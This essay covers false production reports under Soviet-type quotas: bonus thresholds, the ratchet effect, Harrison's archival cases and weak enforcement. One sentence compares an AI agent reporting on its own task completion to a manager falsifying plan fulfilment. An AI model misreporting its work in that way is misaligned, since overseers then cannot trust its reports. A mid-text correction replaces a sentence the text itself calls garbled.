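# False output reports under production quotas

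## Why a quota can make a false report pay

A production quota, or plan, is the amount of output that a producer must deliver in a set period. Quotas were the main instrument of Soviet-type command economies, where the state owned the factories and officials rather than market prices decided what each factory should make. Officials judged a producer by plan fulfilment, which is reported output as a percentage of the quota. A steelworks that reported 95 tons against a quota of 100 had fulfilled 95 percent of its plan.

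The 95 usually came from the steelworks itself. It was a self-report, a statement of results by the party that gains or suffers from them. Many self-reports are honest, but in Soviet factories and farms, in China during the Great Leap Forward (the industrialisation drive that Mao Zedong launched in 1958) and in the cotton fields of Uzbekistan, reported output diverged from real output, sometimes very widely. Russian has a word, *pripiski* ("add-ons"), for goods that someone has entered in the report of plan fulfilment but that do not exist.

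Accounting fraud occurs in every economy, communist or not, where managers run assets that belong to someone else and report the results to the owner, as Harrison (2016) observes in *pripiski (plan fraud)*. An AI agent that carries out a task and then reports whether it has finished is in much the same position. Command economies added the quota, a single number on which nearly everything else in a manager's working life depended.

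### Orders down, figures up

In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, set broad priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided their quotas among factories, farms and offices. According to the economic historian Harrison (2010) in *Forging Success*, industry, construction and transport had quotas in rubles at fixed plan prices, while timber and foodstuffs had quotas in weight or volume. The food quotas were for procurement, the compulsory delivery or sale of farm produce to the state.

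Reports of fulfilment went upward, from farm to district to province, and each level's result was largely the sum of the results below it. State plans had the force of law, so a false entry at any level was a crime, "deception of the state". Managers still made false entries, and the way the state paid them explains much of this.

### The bonus at 100 percent

A Soviet factory director earned a basic salary and, if the factory met its monthly plan, a bonus. This was a threshold bonus, which the state paid in full at 100 percent of the quota and withheld just below it. Joseph Berliner, who studied Soviet factory managers in the 1950s, found that missing the plan by a single percentage point cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Harrison relies on Berliner's figures. Others in the management team shared in the gains, so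 a missed plan disappointed them too. Repeated failure could also permanently damage a career.

In a hypothetical case, a factory director earns a monthly salary of 1,000 and gets a bonus of 300 for reporting 100 percent of his quota. His factory has produced only 92 percent. If he reports 92, he gets no bonus. If he reports 100, he gets 300 unless an inspector catches him, in which case he loses the bonus and a further 2,000 in fines and lost prospects. If the chance of detection is *p*, lying pays on average when 300(1 − *p*) is greater than 2,000*p*, which is true when *p* is below 300/2,300, or about 13 percent.

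Suppose that only the pay scheme changes, and the director earns 3 for each percentage point up to 100, so that full plan fulfilment still brings him 300. An honest report of 92 earns 276, so falsely reporting 100 adds only 24. With the same penalty, the false report pays only if the chance of detection is below 24/2,024, or about 1.2 percent. An inspectorate that catches one false report in twenty would deter this director, but that rate would be far too low to deter the first.

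The gap is widest where the shortfall is smallest:

| True output (percent of quota) | Gain from reporting 100: threshold bonus | Lie pays if detection is below | Gain from reporting 100: pay by the point | Lie pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 300 | 13% | 3 | 0.15% |
| 92 | 300 | 13% | 24 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 300 | 13% | 150 | 7% |

Under the threshold bonus, a one-point lie earns as much as a fifty-point lie and is presumably much harder to spot, so small lies offer the best return for the risk. Larger bonuses within Berliner's range also raise the break-even chance of detection, to 20 percent for a bonus of 500 and 50 percent for a bonus of twice the salary.

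Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, criticizes pay that depends on hitting a target more broadly, arguing that superiors and subordinates both lie when setting the target and that people then game the result. Pay by the point weakens the motive to game the result but doesn't remove it, and it also needs a ceiling. If the director in the example could earn 3 for every point without limit, reporting 150 would bring him an extra 174, and that lie would pay at any chance of detection below 8 percent.

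### Why producers also hide output

A director who could produce 110 percent of his quota had good reason to hide it. Planners commonly considered the current period's result when setting the next quota, and a good result raised it. This is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the practice "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and describes the manager's problem as a trade-off between a higher reward now and a more ambitious target later.

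Suppose the director with the threshold bonus also earns 3 for each point above 100. Reporting 110 brings him an extra 30 this month. If the planners then raise his quota by a tenth, a month of late deliveries that would have left him just above the old quota leaves him below the new one, and he loses the 300 bonus. Reporting 110 is worthwhile only if the higher quota costs him, on average, less than 30 in lost bonuses over all the months that follow, and most directors would not take that risk.

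Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, work out when a firm does better by hiding its efficiency. In their model, a planner deals over two periods with a firm that is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. If an efficient firm produces what it can, it reveals its type, and the planner sets second-period terms that leave it no surplus. If it imitates an inefficient firm, it gives up some profit, *A*, in the first period but earns a surplus, π, in the second, because the planner has to offer terms on which an inefficient firm could survive. This surplus grows with the planner's belief that the firm is inefficient. Let ν be the probability the planner initially assigns to the firm being inefficient, and δ the weight the firm puts on the future. The efficient firm reveals itself if *A* is at least δπ(1),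 where π(1) is the surplus when the planner is certain that the firm is inefficient. It hides if *A* is at most δπ(ν). If *A* is between these two values, it hides some of the time.

A planner could avoid the worst of this by promising in advance how he would revise the quota. Freixas and colleagues show that he would always do at least as well with such a promise as without it. But it is hard to make anyone believe him, because he can change the terms whenever he likes and his successor may not feel bound by them.

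Experiments support this mechanism. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects, which almost vanished when they introduced labour market competition. But a Soviet factory had no rival planner to turn to. The *Liberman Proposal*, a Soviet reform text, treats the resulting underestimates as common knowledge and states that enterprises' own calculations are, "as a rule, far lower than their true potentials".

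The same director could easily both hide output and invent it. In a good month he reports 101 percent of his quota and hides the rest, and in a bad month he invents whatever he needs to reach 100. He has little reason to invent more, since a false 115 would raise his quota for the next year. The limited archival evidence fits this account. Among the party investigations of false reports that Harrison collected, 16 give the level of fulfilment that the manager claimed. The lowest was 100 percent and the median 100.9, even though the state rewarded overfulfilment generously. The sample is small and includes only cases that came to light, but the pattern is what a threshold bonus and a ratchet would jointly produce. It also made the reports hard to interpret in Moscow, because a factory that had struggled and one that had coasted could report nearly the same number.

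### Dividing effort between production and deception

Harrison combines these pressures in a simple model. A manager has a fixed stock of resources and must show that he has met the quota, whether through production, deception or a mixture. To deceive, he must doctor documents, keep other people quiet and live with the risk of exposure. Each further unit, real or false, adds more to his burden than the one before. The least burdensome way to reach the quota is the mixture at which the last real unit adds as much burden as the last false one.

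Harrison gives the argument in words, but a numerical example makes the predictions easier to see. Let *x* be real output and *d* false output, with *x* + *d* equal to the quota. Suppose the last real unit costs *x* and the last false unit costs 9*d*, so the cost of the last unit rises nine times as fast for false output as for real output. With a quota of 100, the two costs are equal at 90 real units and 10 false ones.

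If the quota rises to 120, the manager produces 108 units and invents 12. The planner gets more steel as well as more false output, which helps to explain why he might keep pressing for more even if he suspects the figures. A supply failure is worse for the planner. If the quota is 100 and shortages double the cost of each real unit, real output falls to about 82 and false output rises to about 18, while the reported total stays at 100. Heavier penalties or rewards for informers reduce false output. If they double the cost of deception while supplies are normal, the manager produces about 95 units and invents about 5.

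Harrison concludes from the model that every manager lies to some extent all the time and that complete honesty is never the best choice. That holds only if reporting the first false unit has almost no downside for the manager. A manager who has a conscience, or who needs an accomplice to tell even a small lie, may well report honestly when supplies are good. The predictions about harder quotas and failed supplies seem to me to withstand this objection better than the claim that every manager lies.

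*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "The predictions about harder quotas and failed supplies survive such an entry price; the claim about universal dishonesty does not."*

Scholars have long disagreed about whether managers cheated more when the plan was harder to meet. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed a law of "equal cheating", which holds that managers falsify about as much in one year as in the next, so reported growth rates are roughly right even if reported output levels are not. Stephen Shenfield argued in 1983 that fraud would rise and fall with the difficulty of the plan. Harrison sides with Shenfield because the party's investigations show fraud coming in waves. The waves are good evidence against Nove's law, but weaker evidence that the plan's difficulty caused them. Harrison concedes in his earlier paper that they have no obvious trigger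 in economic conditions, and he suggests that managers were also copying one another.

PricewaterhouseCoopers' *The Global Economic Crime Survey* (2009) provides evidence from outside the Soviet Union. It covered 3,037 organisations in 54 countries, and Harrison obtained unpublished figures for the 2,614 that described how they paid their senior executives. Of the firms that gave these executives no performance-related pay, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud in the past year, compared with 10.5 percent where such pay was up to half of the executives' total pay and 15.5 percent where it was more than half.

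Incentives may not fully explain this correlation. Large organisations reported more fraud of every kind, and so did those that looked for it most often. Some 51 percent of firms with monthly fraud risk assessments reported some fraud, compared with 26 percent of firms with no assessments. If such firms also tie more of their executives' pay to results, part of the correlation is not due to incentives. Theft of assets was also most common where variable pay was highest, although stealing from the firm does not help anyone meet a target. However, accounting fraud rose more steeply than fraud in general, which went from 20 percent of firms with no variable pay to 36 percent of those with mostly variable pay. PricewaterhouseCoopers says only that the contrast "may suggest" a correlation.

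The same survey gives little support to the prediction about bad times. By Harrison's figures, accounting fraud had occurred at 11.7 percent of firms with falling sales and 10.9 percent of the rest.

### Why a superior makes a poor checker

A false output report leaves someone short of goods. Harrison imagines an enterprise that claims 100 tons of steel and delivers 70. The state purchaser and the steel users further down the line are then short of 30 tons, and all of them have a reason to complain. The lie therefore usually needs the collusion of people who could expose it. Buyers had to be won over, though superiors often needed no persuading.

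If a province has ten factories, each with a quota of 100, and nine produce exactly 100 while the tenth produces 92, the provincial total is 992 out of 1,000, or 99.2 percent. An honest report from the tenth director would then show that the whole province had missed its plan. If Moscow judges the provincial party secretary by whether his province meets its plan, he fails if it falls even slightly short, just as the director does with his quota. He would therefore hurt himself by exposing the missing eight units, whereas accepting a false report of 100 does him no harm unless someone else finds out.

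Harrison writes that local party and government officials won promotion, or avoided criticism, by reporting that everyone below them had fulfilled the plan smoothly, which could make them willing accomplices in false reporting. His records are consistent with this. Party investigators accused 454 people in the 88 cases they considered proven between 1943 and 1962. About a fifth of the accused were the producer's superiors in the local party, local government or the ministry, and another 8 percent were buyers.

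An independent check is a measurement by someone who neither produced the output nor gains from a high figure. Even a conscientious superior cannot provide one, because he gains from a high figure. A leader at the top of the hierarchy has a similar problem, since exposing widespread false reports may force him to admit that his quotas were impossible to meet. Harrison suggests that when a ruler could not admit such a mistake, the next best outcome for all of them could be for the manager to lie and everyone around him to collude.

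## How Soviet managers falsified plan fulfilment, 1943–1962

During the Soviet period, outsiders learned about false output reports mainly from Soviet newspapers and emigrants. Censors controlled the newspapers, and the state let only low-level personnel leave, many of whom knew of frauds only second-hand. The archives hold better evidence in the reports that investigators and court officials wrote for their superiors. These reports usually name the people involved and sometimes give the amounts. Harrison took two sets of them from microfilm at the Hoover Institution and used them to work out what managers did.

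### Two sets of case files

In July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree against false plan reports, and between October 1946 and June 1947 courts held 160 trials. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics had to report on them to Moscow every month. Their reports summarise 59 of the trials, typically in a few lines. The smaller republics described about three quarters of their cases, but Russia described only about a quarter of the 121 it listed. Harrison thinks the Russian officials probably picked the more notable ones, so serious or complicated frauds may be over-represented.

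The second set comes from the Communist Party. Most managers were party members, and a member could not appear in court until the party had investigated and expelled him. Local committees did most of this work, but the party control commission in Moscow, which dealt with misconduct by members, investigated some cases itself. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and chose about 1,000 to investigate. Its files from 1943 to 1962 contain just 101 complaints about false plan reports. Investigators upheld 88 and rejected 13. How the commission chose its cases is unknown, though it may well have preferred big ones. It also heard mostly about places near Moscow. The fifth of the population living closest to the city accounted for more than half of the upheld cases but fewer than one in ten of the trials.

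Both sets consist of frauds that somebody exposed and that an official thought worth writing up, so they are not a representative sample of Soviet managers. They are good evidence of the methods managers used, but a poor basis for estimating how many managers falsified reports.

The frauds in the trial and party investigation files were large. In cases with enough detail to calculate it, falsely reported output averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials (10 cases) and 22 percent in the party investigations (29 cases). The frauds in the party files lasted between seven and eight months on average. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles per trial and nearly 1.7 million per party case, when the average public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month. A few enormous cases raise these averages, but the median party case still cost the state 329,000 rubles. The participants'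 own gains, mostly bonuses for plans they had not fulfilled, were generally smaller than the losses.

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager covered the gap between his output and his quota. The methods differ mainly in how many outsiders had to keep quiet, starting with the buyer, who would normally be the first to notice missing goods.

### Hidden reserves

The safest way for a director to get through a bad month was to keep spare materials, machines or workers. He could use them when a delivery failed, without telling anyone outside the factory. He had to hide them because he was not authorised to hold them, and because planners who found out would have made him use them immediately.

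Some managers reported their output truthfully but understated the inputs they had used. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its output quota using machines it was not supposed to have, and in 1953 a building materials factory near Moscow met its quota using more workers than its plan allowed. Both factories also had targets for productivity, which is output divided by the machines or workers used, and they could reach those targets only by leaving some of the machines or workers out of the calculation. This also counted as deception under the law.

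In Denau, a cotton-growing area in southern Uzbekistan, the local party secretary and a group of farm managers left more than ten thousand acres of cotton out of their reports in 1956 and again in 1957, according to Harrison (2009), in *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?*. They still counted the cotton from those acres in the harvest, which raised the reported yield. To take invented numbers, if farms pick 30,000 tons from 50,000 acres, their yield is 0.6 tons an acre. If they declare only 40,000 acres, the same harvest raises the reported yield by a quarter, to 0.75 tons. Denau's reported yield beat Moscow's target, and the state made the secretary and his colleagues "heroes of socialist labour".

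The main danger with hidden reserves came from insiders. Anonymous letters about the missing acres reached Moscow, but Moscow sent them back to the provincial party committee, which passed them to the Denau committee, which filed them away. The scheme came to light because the same officials had persecuted a pensioner named Nikolaenko, who kept writing to newspapers about mismanagement at a local farm. They had him arrested on a charge of planning murder and later sent him to a psychiatric clinic, where the doctors found nothing wrong with him. He appealed to the party control commission, and an investigator came from Moscow in 1959 to look into his treatment and also found out about the cotton.

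The party files contain only five cases of hidden reserves. In all five, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider exposed him by complaining about corruption, nepotism or some other abuse. Harrison suggests that there are so few cases because the method usually worked. Berliner's interviews support this explanation over the alternative that few managers hid reserves, because former Soviet managers told him that hidden stocks were a manager's first protection against failed deliveries.

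### Borrowing from the next month

A manager without reserves could borrow output from the following month. He reported goods as finished while they were still in the workshop, completed them after the deadline and hoped to catch up later. The buyer had to cooperate by signing for goods that had not arrived.

On 31 August 1943 Moroz, the director of tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported to Moscow that the factory had fulfilled its August plan by 100 percent. It did not complete the August quota until 15 September, and on 30 September it still had 44 percent of that month's quota to produce. The provincial party secretary for the tank industry knew about the shortfall but did not report it, and told Moroz to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October Moroz reported that the factory had fulfilled its September plan by 100.3 percent. The factory completed the September quota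 on 15 October. It reported no output for the first two weeks of October because it had already claimed that output for September.

These dates also show why borrowing was hard to stop. Between 15 September and 15 October the factory produced a full month's quota, so it was working at roughly the speed the plan required. But at that speed it would always stay half a month behind. A single shortfall therefore committed Moroz to a false report every month until the factory had made half a month's output on top of its normal quotas. Another failed delivery in the meantime would have put it further behind.

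Borrowing from later production had a more limited effect on the statistics, because it falsified the date of output more than the amount. A factory that was half a month behind at the end of December overstated its annual output by about 4 percent at most, and if it had been equally far behind a year earlier, its annual total was correct.

The success of the arrangement at factory no. 255 put it under strain. On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated Moroz on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers were indignant because they knew they had not earned the prize. Harrison reports in the 2009 version of his study that Moroz then concealed the minister's congratulations. The workers' grumbling probably helped expose the fraud.

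Harrison explains in *pripiski (plan fraud)* that the buyer in such a scheme in effect lent the seller the missing goods and trusted him to deliver them in the next period. The buyer did this to keep the seller's goodwill, and because the seller could treat him even worse in future. Complaining would not have got him the goods in any case, since they did not yet exist.

How long a customer could wait for goods he had signed for but not received depended on his own plan. Suppose a machine works uses 100 tons of steel a month and has 40 tons hidden in reserve. If its supplier delivers only 70 tons, the works can sign for 100 and take the other 30 from its reserve. But if the ministry raises its quota by a fifth that month, the works needs 120 tons and has only 110. Its manager must then choose between protecting his supplier and fulfilling his own plan. The particular risk of borrowing was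 that a supplier could do everything he had promised and still lose his cover because his customer's quota changed.

These motives are plausible but largely inferred. In Harrison's account of factory no. 255, the accomplice investigators caught in the act was the party secretary, and the buyer is not mentioned.

None of the 21 borrowing cases in the party files came from agriculture, and nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowing. Borrowing may also explain part of what Western economists called "storming", the rush of work that Soviet factories were notorious for at the end of each month. A factory that works steadily but spends the first weeks of each month finishing goods it has already reported will report little output early in the month and a great deal at the end. A factory that idles for three weeks and then works frantically will report the same pattern, so output reports cannot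 be used to tell the two apart. Harrison wonders whether storming ever really existed, or whether managers blamed an undisciplined workforce to cover up their borrowing.

### Unfinished flats and invented journeys

Some managers reported plan fulfilment even though they had neither reserves nor any prospect of catching up. They hoped that they would have moved to another job before anyone noticed, or that the buyer would be too careless or indifferent to complain. They usually did this by delivering something worse than the plan required.

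Another case from Cheliabinsk involved housing. In July 1957 the government of Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and cities came under pressure to show quick results. Cheliabinsk reported rapid progress, but in each year from 1958 to 1960 it completed more than half of its annual housing plan in December. In the last days of December 1960, the city's party and government leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks, with 50,000 square metres of space, as finished, although they lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. A new boarding school and four of six new kindergartens were closed or had never opened. The city had already run up repair bills of 16 million rubles for housing added in 1958 and 11 million for housing added in 1959.

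The leaders who certified the buildings were also responsible for fulfilling the construction plan, and their administration collected the bonuses. The city executive illegally reduced its construction plan for 1959, failed to complete even the reduced plan, and then shared out a million rubles for fulfilling it. The residents could see what was missing, but certification did not require their signatures. They protested loudly, and the local press took up the story, but the provincial party defended the officials. An investigator from Moscow looked into the affair only after the press criticism had changed nothing.

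Other falsification was less visible. A brick factory near Moscow that used prison labour counted 345,500 bricks towards its plan for December 1951, although nobody graded them until January. It also mixed substandard bricks with good ones. In 1960 officials in Kalinin province, northwest of Moscow, counted nearly 20 tons of inedible meat towards their purchasing plan and hoped to sell much of it back to the farms that had supplied it. A transport depot recorded journeys that its drivers had not made.

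A furniture factory whose quota was set in rubles cheated by valuing its output at provisional prices higher than the ones the authorities later confirmed. For example, entering a table at 110 rubles instead of 100 would raise reported output by 10 percent with no increase in production.

Buyers who received poor goods were less reliable accomplices than buyers waiting for a late delivery, because they had no delivery still to come and so had less reason to keep quiet. But Harrison suggests that they often could not prove that anything was wrong, or were afraid of getting something worse next time.

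### Joint schemes of buyer and seller

A farm could not use the first two weeks of the next month to make up for a failed harvest. A farm manager who fell short needed a buyer who would record a sale even if the goods never arrived, and could get one by making the false sale count towards the buyer's plan too. Twenty-two of the 23 joint schemes in the party files were in agriculture.

One method was the buy-back. State procurement offices could issue a storage certificate stating that a farm had sold its produce to the state and was storing it for later delivery. The farm could use the certificate to show that it had met its quota. If it then failed to deliver, it had to buy the missing goods back at the retail price, which was the state's buying price plus the shops' margin and taxes.

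In 1960 the rural provinces of western Ukraine had a quota of 607,000 tons of potatoes for the industrial east. On 1 November they were 147,000 tons short, almost a quarter of the total. The Ukrainian government let them fill the gap with storage certificates for potatoes that they would ship in the spring. On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch, a rural district in Zhitomir province, met the managers of the local collective farms and gave them receipts for 2,000 tons. The procurement office paid the farms the state's buying price of 340 rubles a ton. When delivery was due in the spring, the farms no longer had the potatoes, so they bought them back on paper at 700 rubles a ton.

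| | Collective farms (rubles) | Procurement office (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1960: office buys 2,000 tons at 340 | +680,000 | −680,000 |
| Spring 1961: farms buy back 2,000 tons at 700 | −1,400,000 | +1,400,000 |
| Balance | −720,000 | +720,000 |
| Potatoes delivered | none | none |

The farms had paid 360 rubles a ton to be credited with potato deliveries they had not made. The procurement office benefited even more, because its books showed that it had bought 2,000 tons and sold them at the normal margin, as its plan required. An official who compared the farms' receipts with the office's records would have found that they matched. The accounts did not show that workers in eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes.

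Harrison points out that such schemes still left traces. Farms ran down their money until they could not pay their members, and people in the towns had cash they could not spend while shops reported healthy sales. But someone had to connect these signs, and each could have had a more innocent explanation.

It is less certain how much of this the people in Ovruch planned in advance. If the farms had 2,000 tons in November and their members ate them over the winter, the scheme began as borrowing and ended in default. If the potatoes never existed, it was fraud from the start. Harrison treats a shared expectation of default as the mark of a joint scheme, and he notes that the contract fixed the buy-back price in advance. But an honest contract would also include a penalty for non-delivery, so the stronger evidence is that investigators found similar schemes with milk and butter across Zhitomir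 province. This makes an accidental default in Ovruch harder to believe.

In the fraud Harrison calls the carousel, the goods were real, but the state bought them twice. Krasnyi Kholm, a district in Kalinin province, had a procurement quota of 38.4 tons of dairy products for 1958. In December its leaders saw that they would miss it. They called a dozen farm managers together and told them to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The local agricultural inspectorate advised the farms' accountants not to obstruct the payments. The consumer union, which ran rural trade, issued passes for the journeys by road and rail. The buyers came back with one and a half tons, about 4 percent of the quota, which the farms then sold to the state.

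Another farm had already sold that butter to the state. Procurement figures therefore showed three tons when cows had produced one and a half, and retail sales would also show three tons once the butter got back to the shops. The Krasnyi Kholm farms lost money on every kilogram because they bought at the retail price and sold at the lower state price. Families in the towns where the farms had bought the butter went without it.

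Industrial managers occasionally used the same trick. In 1960 one Leningrad brewery, Red Bavaria, bought malt worth 1.7 million rubles from another, Stepan Razin, then sold a similar quantity back for a similar sum. Each counted its sale towards its plan. Harrison reports that the false sales amounted to only one or two percent of each brewery's quarterly plan, but that was just enough to lift both over 100 percent, the threshold for a bonus.

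In three of the 59 trials, the seller had bribed a state buyer to provide a false receipt. Such bribery seems to have been less typical of the joint schemes in the party files. The files give no figure for private gain in any of these schemes, and only 17 percent of the schemes involved other offences, compared with 67 percent of the plain deceptions. Some of the officials may still have profited, but they spent the farms' money on meeting a quota, which fits Harrison's view that they were mainly protecting their careers and their district's reputation.

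A joint scheme reduced the risk that the buyer would talk, but the public could notice if many districts ran one at once. One district could buy butter in its neighbours' shops, but if all the neighbours did the same, they competed for the same butter and emptied the shops. These schemes were therefore most likely to fail when a bad harvest or an impossible quota hit a whole region, which was also when managers most needed them. Investigators found no joint schemes in wartime, but by the late 1950s they had become the dominant type, and they were central to the Ryazan meat scandal of 1961.

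The party files suggest that frauds grew larger as the methods became more elaborate. Harrison measures a fraud's size by multiplying the false share of the plan by the fraud's duration in years, so a 20 percent fraud kept up for six months counts as 10 percent of a year's plan.

| Method | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, percent of a year's plan | Main risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
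| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3 (1 case) | An insider complains |
| Borrowing from the next period | 21 | 0% | 7 (12 cases) | The buyer's own quota rises |
| Plain deception | 15 | 20% | 17 (4 cases) | The buyer complains |
| Joint scheme | 23 | 96% | 18 (9 cases) | Too many others do the same |

Another 31 cases were too vague to classify, and a few involved more than one method. With so few measurements, the difference between 17 and 18 percent is not meaningful, and the 3 percent figure comes from a single factory or farm. The gap between borrowing and the two larger types is more believable, because a debt that the manager means to repay cannot grow much before repayment becomes impossible.

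### Claims that stayed close to 100 percent

Although the real shortfalls varied enormously, the false claims rarely exceeded the plan by more than one or two percent, as expected from the threshold bonus and the ratchet effect. Moroz's reports of 100 and 100.3 percent were typical. Managers also had reason for restraint because a buyer had to sign for each additional false ton. Because the claims were so alike, Moscow could not have identified the worst offenders by looking for implausibly good results.

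### What the émigrés remembered

Former Soviet managers and officials who spoke to Western researchers described much smaller frauds. Berliner's informants told him that "taking a figure out of the air" was a great crime that people rarely risked, although they often "prolonged the day" by counting the next period's output towards the current one. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson interviewed former statistical staff and concluded in 1986 that false additions were widespread but "not as a general rule large". A former ministry official told them that no serious person would falsify a report, because "everyone is checking up all the time". Two years later Susan Linz published similar findings from her interviews. Apart from the accountants, nearly all her respondents knew about falsified reports, and they consistently said the amounts were marginal.

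The archives contain very few small frauds. Among the cases with a known percentage, the fraud amounted to less than 1.7 percent of the plan in only about a tenth of the trials, and less than 3.4 percent in only about a tenth of the party investigations.

Harrison argues that both pictures can be right, because small frauds seldom reached a court or a party investigator. To estimate how many went unreported, he borrows a ratio from research on scientific misconduct. In a review of 18 surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data, while 34 percent admitted to lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient data points. That makes 17 minor offenders for every major one. Harrison then supposes that one in every 20 reported Soviet cases was minor and that a third of all major frauds were reported. The 19 major cases in every 20 would then represent 57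 major frauds, and 17 minor frauds for each of those makes 969, of which only one was reported.

The calculation shows how much petty fraud could be missing from the files, but not that petty fraud was common. Using the scientists' ratio assumes that it was, and scientists who drop a data point are not in the same position as a director whose bonus depends on the last one percent. If the true ratio were five to one, more than 280 minor frauds would still be missing from the files for each one recorded. The evidence that petty fraud was common comes from the émigrés, and the calculation explains why the archives do not contradict them.

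Timing may also account for some of the difference. Shenfield, Hanson and Linz published their interviews in the 1980s, more than twenty years after the last case in the party files, and Harrison has no comparable records for those later years. Berliner's 1957 book was about factories, while the most elaborate schemes in the archives took place on farms, mostly after he had finished his research.

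The archives are harder to reconcile with the former official's belief that constant checking made large frauds too dangerous. The managers in the party files falsified more than a fifth of their plans on average and kept it up for over seven months, often with the knowledge of the officials who should have been checking.

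## Why Soviet inspections and trials did not stop false reporting

Many people checked on Soviet managers, a former ministry official recalled. Stalin knew that ministries and provincial party leaders benefited from good figures, so he relied on a few specialised bodies to tell him the truth, those responsible for planning, statistics, party discipline and policing.

The statistical office compiled producers' own reports, so its totals were only as accurate as those reports unless somebody checked on site. Prosecutors could take managers to court, but had to wait for the party to deal with its own members first. The party control commission came closest to an independent check, because it had its own investigators and no output quota to fulfil. One of its regional officials exposed tank factory no. 255 by auditing it, but the commission more often relied on informants who wrote to it.

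In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that false additions to output reports were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring. The official said that criminal punishment was rare and that enforcement was weaker against more important offenders. The records Harrison collected mostly support this description.

### The campaign of 1946–1947

In the secret decree of 16 July 1946, the government called false plan reports a "criminal, anti-state practice" and criticised prosecutors and courts for their "liberalism" towards it. Between October 1946 and January 1947, according to Harrison's 2009 version, the courts heard 129 cases against 249 people and convicted 242 of them. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences, which Moscow approved. A handful got suspended sentences or forced labour at their usual workplace on reduced pay. Moscow criticised and appealed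 against these lighter sentences.

The campaign soon faded. Russian courts heard about 40 cases in October 1946 and fewer in each of the next three months. By June 1947 the total for the whole country had reached 160, and the Russian minister of justice asked Moscow to excuse him from further monthly reports, saying that there were hardly any new cases and that none concerned an offence committed since the decree. In December a deputy minister in Kazakhstan wrote that the courts there had seen no cases since April, and asked whether he still had to report. At least seven republics had never sent a report.

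The Russian minister's letter probably means that prosecutors had stopped looking for false reports. It could instead mean that the decree had frightened managers into honesty, but the minister, like the managers, was reporting on how well his own organization had carried out an order, and the party files show a new wave of fraud that peaked in 1952. Harrison concludes that the normal number of trials for false plan reports was zero.

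The campaign against false reporting was tiny by Stalin's standards. The country had tens of thousands of farms and factories, and even if there had been only 20,000, 160 trials would have reached fewer than one in a hundred. A campaign against bribery, launched in May 1946, led to more than 5,000 sentences in 1947. In 1948 alone, after a June 1947 law on the theft of state property, courts jailed more than 300,000 people for six years or longer. The comparison with theft exaggerates the difference in zeal, since any worker or farmhand could steal but few people were in a position to falsify a plan report. Bribery is a fairer comparison because it usually involved an official, but the gap there is still very large.

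### What the courts punished

The managers who did come to trial could be punished severely. In 11 of the 58 trials for which Harrison could compare the heaviest sentences, that sentence was death or ten years in prison, the maximum term. In another nine, nobody went to prison. He used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to find out why the sentences differed.

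The number of people on trial was the most consistent factor in sentence length. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added three to five months to the average sentence and about a year to the heaviest one. By that estimate, the leader of a group of five could expect about four more years in prison than a manager who acted alone, if the fraud per person was the same.

Sentences were less closely linked to the size of the fraud. The average sentence rose by about a year for every 16 percentage points of the plan that each defendant had falsified, but the effect on the heaviest sentence could not be distinguished from chance. The state's loss in rubles had no reliable effect on either. Only ten of the trial summaries give the share of the plan that was falsified, while all of them give the number of defendants. Judges may therefore have given more weight to the size of a fraud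 than the surviving figures show, and the number of defendants may partly reflect how serious the fraud was in ways the summaries left out.

Judges may have punished conspiracy for its own sake, which would have made sense because large frauds usually depended on collusion. But this policy would also have given accomplices another motive to keep quiet, since naming another participant risked lengthening the whole group's sentences, including their own.

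Few of the defendants were powerful. Only nine of the 163 people in the trial summaries were the producer's superiors in the party or local government, although such people made up about a fifth of the accused in the party files. Location also seems to have affected sentences. In one version of Harrison's analysis, each doubling of the distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average sentence. In another, being tried in Russia rather than another republic reduced it by 15 months. He suspects that managers near the centre had better connections or were more valuable to the regime. Courts in different republics may also have had different habits, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

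### Reprimands instead of prison

Outside the campaign, the party dealt with most offenders itself. Four in five of the cases that the control commission upheld ended in reassignment or a milder penalty. "Removal from post" usually meant a move to another job in the same ministry, sometimes at the same level. Reprimands were routine for managers and often had no lasting effect.

Expulsion from the party was much more serious, because it ended a manager's career and opened the way to a trial. Harrison found only four cases of expulsion. In two others, a ministry dismissed someone without offering him another post. Ten cases, about one in seven of those with a known outcome, went to prosecutors or were recommended for referral. Yet the average loss to the state in the party cases was more than 13 times that in the trials. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the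 fraud, the method or the number of people involved.

Investigators often recorded that the false output had been removed from the plan figures, so an investigation could at least correct the record. Investigators closed the file as quickly as they could when they learned that a ministry or local committee had already disciplined the offenders.

Prosecutors had their own reasons for letting cases go. A file of seven cases from 1948 and 1949 contains several:

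- They dropped a case over 40,000 rubles in illegal bonuses at an engineering factory because the managers had since left.
- They abandoned another, over nearly 70,000 rubles of fictitious construction work, because the project had changed managers so often that they could not decide whom to blame.
- They dropped a third because it was a first offence, and resumed it only after a higher official had reviewed the decision.
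- At Azovstal, one of the country's great steelworks, three managers had secured nearly 130,000 rubles in illegal bonuses. The prosecutors waived the charges because the party had reprimanded the men and they had promised to pay the money back.

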